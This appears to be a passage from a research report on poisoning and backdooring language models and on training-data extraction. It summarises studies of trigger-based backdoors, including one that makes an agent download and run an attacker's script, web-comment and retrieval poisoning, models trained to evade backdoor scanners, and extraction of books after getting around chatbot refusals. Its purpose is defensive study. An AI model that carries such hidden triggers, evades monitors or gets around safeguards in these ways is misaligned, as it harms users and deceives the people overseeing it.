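A second experiment used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed to see more of them when many fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of separate training steps to learn, and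 one batch provides only one step.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time in datasets of up to 100,000 examples. If the hospital's model behaved similarly, a records clerk could plant a backdoor by altering fewer than 1% of its 10,000 notes.

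### Why a fixed number matters more than a percentage

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so an attack would get harder as the training data grew. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million tokens to poison the largest model in the experiment, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 6 million documents.

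If 250 documents are enough to poison a training set of any size, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow. It may even become easier, because a larger training set draws on more websites where an attacker can place text.

Clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because it does not contain the trigger, so it rarely corrects what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. Clean text is more likely to dilute poison that teaches a slanted belief, because ordinary text about the same subject can contradict that belief.

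Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and today's largest models are far bigger. Their main backdoor did little more than break the model's output. An attacker could use it to make a service fail on certain inputs, but not to steal data or make the model give dangerous advice.

### Does a backdoor survive the rest of training?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their gibberish models this way, but they tested a simple version on the models that switched to German, training them to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%. The test may overstate the protection, because the training targeted the planted behaviour directly. A developer who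 didn't know about that behaviour might not include examples that counter it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". When it appeared in a request, the agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

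This trigger is worrying because an employee of the targeted company could set off the backdoor by asking the agent to work on an ordinary file. The attacker could also change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

The backdoor survived, and the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure may overstate the backdoor's reliability, since an agent that ran the command in only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93%. But an attacker may need only one success to take over a computer. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent was given, the largest model scored 10.5%.

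The format of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note saying that a certain file path now launches the script. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% score, while the conversations produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed the prose as a fact about the world, which later training did not correct. Prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal technical writing.

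This attack took far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and they trained just one model at that level. The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger, even if it depends little on the amount of clean data.

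### Can an outsider get poison into the training set?

In all these experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already examined how an outsider might get it there, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). One route is to buy lapsed domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that the attacker can insert harmful content at any time. Checking the dataset when it is first published therefore does not protect people who download it later.

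Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, which dataset builders copy from periodic snapshots. An attacker who edits an article just before a snapshot may get false text into the copy even if volunteers correct the article minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text.

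Neither route shows what happens when poison is scattered across ordinary websites and developers filter the result. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this using public comment sections. They estimated how often a comment would pass three stages:

- **Posting.** They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
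- **Text extraction.** Software strips out menus and other clutter to leave plain text. The researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own, and 71.9% of these survived.
- **Filtering.** Developers discard pages that look repetitive, are not in English or seem poorly written. Only 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed all the filters.

The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is therefore

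0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would need to try about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

This is a lot of pages for a person but not for a program that posts comments automatically. The program could quickly skip most of them because they have no comments. The attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of posted comments remain after extraction and filtering.

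Posting may be harder than the calculation assumes. In the study, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and an attacker who used only those would have to search more than 800,000 pages. Websites also block spam, but the researchers did not test this because they avoided posting on live sites. The filtering rate comes from one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

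The 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% are also hard to combine with the 250 documents because the comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas each of Souly and colleagues' documents contained hundreds of random tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In documents designed to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%. The kind of backdoor that needs only 250 documents is therefore poorly suited to poisoning through comments.

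Advertisements did not work as a way to poison training data, although an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of websites without the owners approving each advert. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Most slots were empty, because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the adverts appeared, but in separate frames that ordinary text collection does not read. None of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

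### Can comments change a model's preferences?

Graf and colleagues also tested how comments that reached the training data would affect a model. They wrote short questions and answers favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna, and added them to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

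The models next went through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on sample requests and good answers, with no poison in the data. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the scores rose above those of clean models by the following amounts:

| Weights | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
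| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The effect was about the same at every model size before instruction tuning, but much less of it remained in the larger models afterwards. When the researchers removed the labels marking questions and answers, which made the comments harder to spot, the effect disappeared in the largest model.

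Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. The trigger may explain part of the disagreement, though the studies also differ in many other ways. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, where a slanted preference would show. It has less effect on how the model responds to a trigger that the clean examples rarely or never contain.

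Slanting a model also seems to take more work than planting a gibberish backdoor. The lowest poisoning rate Graf and colleagues tried was 0.001%. For their largest model, which was still small, that was about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Poisoning at this rate had a small effect, raising the score by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. At about 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would need roughly 10,000 comments to hold that many tokens. With a 0.13% chance of success per page, they would have to try about 8 million pages to get those comments into the data.

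### How much does poison damage a model in general?

A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything needs to know how the damage grows with the amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion weights on data containing gibberish or unexpected French translations. They then measured perplexity on clean text, where a higher figure means worse predictions, and compared each model with an unpoisoned one:

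damage = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

The damage approximately followed a power law,

damage ≈ C × ε^a

where ε (epsilon) is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and C and a are constants estimated from the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Its error on clean text is w² ÷ 2, which is lowest at w = 0, and its error on the poison is (w − 1)² ÷ 2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

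(1 − ε) × w² ÷ 2 + ε × (w − 1)² ÷ 2

The minimum is at w = ε, where the error on clean text is ε² ÷ 2. The weight moves in proportion to the amount of poison, but the error grows with the square of that amount because the curve is flat at the bottom. Halder and colleagues prove that the same generally holds for any number of weights if the errors change smoothly and training on clean data has a well-defined best solution. The formula can include smaller terms such as ε³, but no fractional powers.

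The exponent determines how much a partial cleanup of a dataset helps. Removing nine-tenths of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of 100 if the exponent is 2, but by a factor of only 20 if it is 1.3.

Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent by heavy tails, the same property that makes average breach costs unstable. If rare examples carry much of the useful information, a training method that limits their influence will miss some of it. A method that gives them more influence also gives more to the poison. Let τ (tau) be the limit on how much any example can count. As τ rises, the error from missing information shrinks in proportion to τ^(−β), while the distortion from poison grows in proportion to ε × τ^γ. The constants β (beta) and γ (gamma) depend on the data. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1 ÷ (β + γ)). Substituting this and squaring the resulting error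 gives

a = 2β ÷ (β + γ)

For example, if β is 2 and γ is 1, the exponent is 4/3. The researchers suggest that training length plays the role of τ in a language model, because longer training picks up weaker patterns in the data. They can solve the mathematics exactly only for a much simpler model, and the link to real language models depends on assumptions they have not proved.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Halder and colleagues measured how well a model handles clean text, and found that the damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Souly and colleagues measured how a model behaves after a trigger, which depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A model can have a working backdoor and almost no general damage. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia models scored within one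 percentage point of the original on every standard test on which they compared the two.

### Documents that a model looks up

Planting a false document for a model to use can be much easier than changing the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. A false document can affect answers as soon as the search finds it, and deleting it removes the source of the problem.

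*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each target question. At the hospital, someone who could add files to the collection of treatment guidelines might change the advice on one drug without affecting other answers.

More elaborate systems are also vulnerable. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) planted a false dataset for three AI systems that carry out scientific research. The systems retrieved it in 84% of runs and drew the false conclusion without any warning in about 50%. In some runs, they rejected the data because it had not been peer-reviewed. In many others, the attack failed only because the search terms were too simple or too complicated to find the dataset. Better search could therefore make such systems easier to deceive, unless they also become better at judging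 what they find.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of successful poisoning outside the laboratory, and the clearest example probably did not involve training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group, which had gained 46,000 followers since January, got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages found at the time of the search, so the group's posts could have affected the answer without changing any model's weights.

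*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign to poison training data by asking website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' web crawlers will find them. The organisers say they want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. The campaign shows that some people have a motive to poison training data, but not that it has harmed any model.

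Companies have also reported poisoning, including about 12 organisations in IBM's 2025 survey. These reports rely on the respondents' own judgement, and some respondents may have counted false documents in a search system as poisoning.

There is even less evidence of the most destructive attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed sources up to August 2026 and found no public case in which a hidden instruction lay dormant in many AI agents and then caused widespread destruction. It did find examples of the separate steps.

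The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. A stolen database may turn up for sale, but a backdoored model can work normally for years if nobody uses the trigger. Even a developer who notices strange behaviour may not be able to tell whether it came from an attacker or from ordinary errors in billions of web pages.

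## Can poisoning be prevented, detected or undone?

Developers can keep a lot of crude poison out of their training data and find some simple backdoors in a finished model. Both defences tend to fail against an attacker who plans for them. Some training methods are mathematically guaranteed to resist poisoning, but only when few examples are poisoned, and they make models less accurate.

### Why good test scores do not rule out a backdoor

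A backdoored model works normally until its trigger appears. If the hospital checks 3,000 discharge letters and finds no missing allergies, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 letters written from similar notes will omit an allergy. That figure does not apply to notes containing the trigger, because the attacker chose a phrase that ordinary notes don't contain.

Trying every possible trigger would take too long. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token phrases. Testing a million of them a second would take about four years, and the trigger might be longer. The tester would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, and a letter that omits an allergy can look normal.

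Even a model's weights may not reveal a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues for certain simple networks. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data has less control, and Khilar cites another argument that any backdoor a model can learn from such data can also be reconstructed from its weights.

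### Records and hashes

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it. Developers can use it to treat risky sources differently. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. They did not test how well these measures work.

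Hashes, the short fingerprints that developers also use when signing models, reveal whether a file has changed. The publisher of a list of web addresses can include a hash of each page or image. People who download the dataset then recalculate the hashes and discard any file that doesn't match. This keeps out content that an attacker has substituted after buying a lapsed domain, but it also discards pages whose owners have only corrected a typo.

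A hash can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher calculated the hash. At the hospital, hashing each note when a doctor signs it would expose a records clerk's later edits, as long as the clerk could not also replace the stored hash. It would not expose a false note that a doctor had signed.

### Filtering and rewriting

Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of poison without specifically detecting it. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters rejected most pages with poisoned comments, but also about 93% of pages with their original comments.

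Removing duplicate documents made no difference in the same test, probably because two different pages containing the same comment are not duplicates. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly revise comments to get them past the filters, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive.

Rewriting web pages with another model removes nearly all gibberish but keeps about two-thirds of slanted claims. It also separates triggers from the behaviour they are meant to set off. When Graf and colleagues rewrote documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger rarely did. Rewriting the hospital's notes would be riskier, because a careless paraphrase could change a dose.

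Some poisoned data contains no suspicious content to remove. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers, after filtering out visible references to a particular politician, country or religion. The models still learned to favour it. None of 11 data-level defences consistently stopped the attack. Two of them, a word-frequency check and a language-model judge, caught every example of a cruder backdoor but less than 6% of this poison, about the rate at which they flagged clean data.

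In some of these tests the defender had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers told the judge exactly how they had made the poison and what it promoted. But most of the training sets contained only poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number. The method would therefore suit a dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data better than someone posting comments on the web.

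### Limiting the influence of each example

During training, developers can cap how far any one example moves the weights. A common way to do this is to shrink large gradients:

capped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

C is the cap. If C is 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The cap is also part of differential privacy, a method for limiting leaks of training data.

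A cap on gradient size does little if the poisoned examples have gradients of ordinary size, and many small changes can still add up to a backdoor. Reducing the size of every training step has an effect similar to a cap's. When Souly and colleagues cut the step size to a sixteenth in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. Smaller steps also slow down learning from clean data.

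### A guarantee by majority vote

A stronger defence is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method of this kind in 2021. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the defences that act during training.

Suppose the hospital wants to classify patients as urgent or not urgent. It divides its 10,000 notes into 50 groups of 200 by record number, which nobody can change, and trains a separate model on each group. For one patient, 38 models vote "urgent" and 12 vote "not urgent".

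Each poisoned note is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Changing a vote takes one from the winner and gives it to the other side, which reduces the lead by two. With 12 poisoned notes, the worst possible result is 26 to 24, and the answer is still "urgent". With 13, it could be a 25–25 tie. In general, the answer cannot change if

number of poisoned examples < (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2

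This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned notes contain, even if the attacker knows about the defence. It applies to each prediction separately. If the vote for a patient is 27 to 23, the prediction is protected against only one poisoned note. The guarantee fails if all 50 models start from the same poisoned base model.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only 200 notes. The hospital must also run 50 models for every patient. For a prediction to withstand 250 poisoned examples, the winning answer would need to lead by more than 500 votes. That would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 20 notes. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of their test predictions against more than 500 added images on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits. On a harder set of photographs, they could guarantee the same share against nine added images.

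Voting is also hard to apply to discharge letters, since 50 models would rarely write the same letter. They could vote on each word, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every word.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

Memorisation, usually a privacy problem, can help to expose a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that works in four steps:

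1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It tests whether each string affects the model as triggers tend to, for example by making its output unusually predictable.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

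The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. Its last step scored each of these behaviours differently, so the hospital would probably need to design another score for missing allergies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 100 of the 100,000 models on a public site had backdoors, and the scanner detected 88% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would find 88 backdoored models and flag 999 clean ones.

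The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, whereas the scanner works better when models also respond to parts of it. Models can also become more selective without any effort by the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that some poisoned models at first responded to phrases similar to the trigger, but largely stopped responding to those phrases after further training on clean text.

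Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. Triggers based on a topic may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a simplified test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. When Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did, they could work out triggers based on meaning for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

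Khilar's method looks for triggers in the weights without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares the result with several clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and in every case the token with the highest standard score was part of the trigger. Correcting for differences in how the models were trained reduced the number of clean models the method flagged from two of six to none.

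Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep this score low. The method did not identify the trigger in any of the eight resulting models. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on normal questions.

A customer who can only send queries to a model has less evidence for detecting a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models their own output and found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. If rounds were independent and every model had the average rate, 100 rounds would find a trigger in 89% of backdoored models and raise a false alarm on 16% of clean ones. But the rate differed between models, reaching 7% in one.

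### Monitoring a model in use

The hospital could instead look for signs that a trigger has just appeared, and hold back the letter for a doctor to check. It would not need to know the trigger in advance.

Researchers often measure such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Matsuoka cites monitors that scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models using internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The false-alarm rate depends on the alert threshold the hospital sets.

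Some attackers can disguise the activations that detectors check. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a method that doesn't rely on them. It scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on a simple trigger in a model with 8 billion weights. It also detected every triggered input in a second model, which had been trained to evade activation checks. That model was trained against a different type of monitor, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work if an attacker trained a model to evade it.

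Finding a sign of the trigger may not show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the response. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in models, then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and rewarding good behaviour. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining also survived later training on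 clean data.

Other experiments suggest, by contrast, that training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples followed by clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. The clean examples were ordinary harmless requests, so the training didn't have to target the planted behaviour. But 100,000 examples is ten times the number of notes the hospital has. Further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor in Pythia much more slowly.

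Whether a backdoor survives safety training also depends on what it makes the model do. In a 2024 study cited by Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned models during pretraining. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived later safety training, while most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it may never train them to stop producing gibberish after a strange phrase.

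Specialised removal methods look more promising than ordinary safety training. *BackFlush* (2026) reduced attack success rates from 95–99% to below 1% for triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns. Matsuoka also cites a method that improved removal by disturbing a model's internal activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, then teaching the model to resist it. The method did not require knowing the trigger.

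Researchers test whether a backdoor has been removed by entering its trigger. The hospital couldn't run this test without knowing the trigger, so it couldn't tell whether the removal had worked. Further training may reduce the risk, but it doesn't justify keeping a model that the hospital has strong reason to suspect.

Retraining from a clean copy is more dependable if the hospital knows when the poisoning began. Suppose its records show that a clerk started altering notes in March. The hospital could go back to its February model and retrain it without the altered notes. If it couldn't tell which of the 2,000 notes added since then were altered, checking them all at five minutes each would take about 167 hours. Leaving out all 2,000 would be quicker, but the model wouldn't learn from the genuine ones.

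## How do models leak the data they were trained on?

Models leak training data because they memorise parts of it. Researchers have recovered several famous books almost in full from a commercial model, and thousands of personal details from models fine-tuned on patient records. Text that appears only once in a large model's training data is usually much harder to recover, and it is often hard even to tell whether the model was trained on it.

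### Why models memorise

During training, a language model learns to give a high probability to each token that comes next in the text. Its error on a token is

error = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. The error is 4.6 if p is 1%, and 0.01 if p is 99%. Learning grammar or medical facts reduces the error on many passages at once. But no general rule predicts a patient's phone number, so the model can reduce its error there only by storing the number.

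Each time a model trains on a passage, its weights shift to make that passage slightly more probable. These shifts add up when a passage appears hundreds of times, but later training may undo the effect of a single appearance. Larger models memorise more, partly because they have more weights in which to store details. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which memorisation rose consistently with both repetition and model size.

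Li and colleagues saw signs of both effects in Meditron, a medical language model. They prompted it with 50-token excerpts from clinical guidelines in its training data. The version with 7 billion weights reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens from the original in 10.5% of cases, and the version with 70 billion did so in 21.8%. Llama 2, the general-purpose model underlying the smaller version, did so in only 1.2%. The researchers read 400 of the passages that the smaller version had reproduced and found that 192 were copies of the same website disclaimer.

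Some memorisation is useful. A medical model, for example, should recall the standard dose of a drug exactly. But training rewards the model for memorising a patient's address in the same way that it rewards memorising a dose.

### How researchers measure extraction

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The model continues the text, choosing the most probable token at every step. If its next 50 tokens (about 38 words) match the original exactly, the researchers count the passage as extracted.

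This test misses a lot, because most deployed models choose at random among the likelier tokens and so give different answers each time. A better measure is the probability that the model produces the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probability that it will reproduce a given passage in one pass, without generating any text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give the example of an early Llama model with 13 billion weights, which had a 14.3% chance of producing the next 50 tokens of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. The standard test counted this as a failure because choosing the most probable token at each step produced a slightly different version.

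An attacker can also try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *Gatsby* passage, 15 attempts give a 90% chance of success. If p is only 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 2,300 attempts, which a program can easily make. Even 0.1% is high for a specific sequence of 50 tokens, since it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

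Exact matching also misses copies with trivial differences, such as a changed comma. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. In the version with 32 billion weights, the standard test found 0.61% of the passages. The figure rose to 2.57% when they counted any passage that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing with no more than five token edits. The same method found 240 extractable sequences from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and 4,324 in the version with 70 billion.

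These tests measure what a model has stored, which is different from what an attacker would find, because the researchers already have the text they are looking for. An attacker who has the first half of a patient's note might use it to get the second half, but one who has none of the text must generate a lot of output and then work out which parts are real.

### Whole books from commercial models

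Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these safeguards on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

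To measure how much of the book was reproduced, the researchers looked for stretches of it that appeared in the output in the right order. They joined stretches separated by only a few differing words, discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words, and divided the remaining matches by the length of the book. This method tends to underestimate the amount reproduced because it ignores short passages and text that appears out of order.

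| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | — |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
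| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | <0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | — |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0% | — |

A dash means the paper gives no result. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its main text gives slightly higher ones for the first Harry Potter book, including 95.8% for Claude. For a thirteenth book, *The Duchess War*, the first step failed with all four models.

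The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 usually refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter, so refusals partly explain its low figures. Small percentages can also represent long passages. The 3.9% of Harry Potter recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

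Extracting the first Harry Potter book cost about $120 with Claude, $8 with Grok and $2.44 with Gemini. In the experiment, refusals and filters did not reliably stop the models from outputting memorised text. The researchers told the four companies about the procedure in September 2025, and it still worked on some of their systems 90 days later.

Most of these books were chosen because another model had memorised them heavily, so a typical book would probably score lower. Famous books are also unusually easy to memorise because the web contains many copies of them and quotations from them. A patient's note may appear in the training data only once, so these results are a poor guide to how often a model would reproduce it.

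### Telling memory from guesswork

A model can produce text from its training data without having memorised it. In the extreme case, a capable chatbot can repeat any passage that a user gives it and asks it to copy. More subtly, a model can guess the text. A model trained on many discharge letters can complete "The patient was discharged home in stable" without having been trained on the letter that sentence comes from.

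Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that researchers must compare how often a model reproduces its training text with how often it reproduces similar text it never saw. They gave OLMo 2 the start of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it had not. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be guesswork.

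When a match had to be 50 tokens long, the model almost never produced one by guessing. It reproduced 0.74% of the passages it had seen and only one of the 5,000 others, and that one turned out to be in the training data too. The usual 50-token test therefore works well, but studies that count shorter matches can seriously overstate memorisation.

The same comparison can test a single passage. The researchers score the passage by how probable the model finds it, score a set of similar unseen passages in the same way, and calculate

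p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

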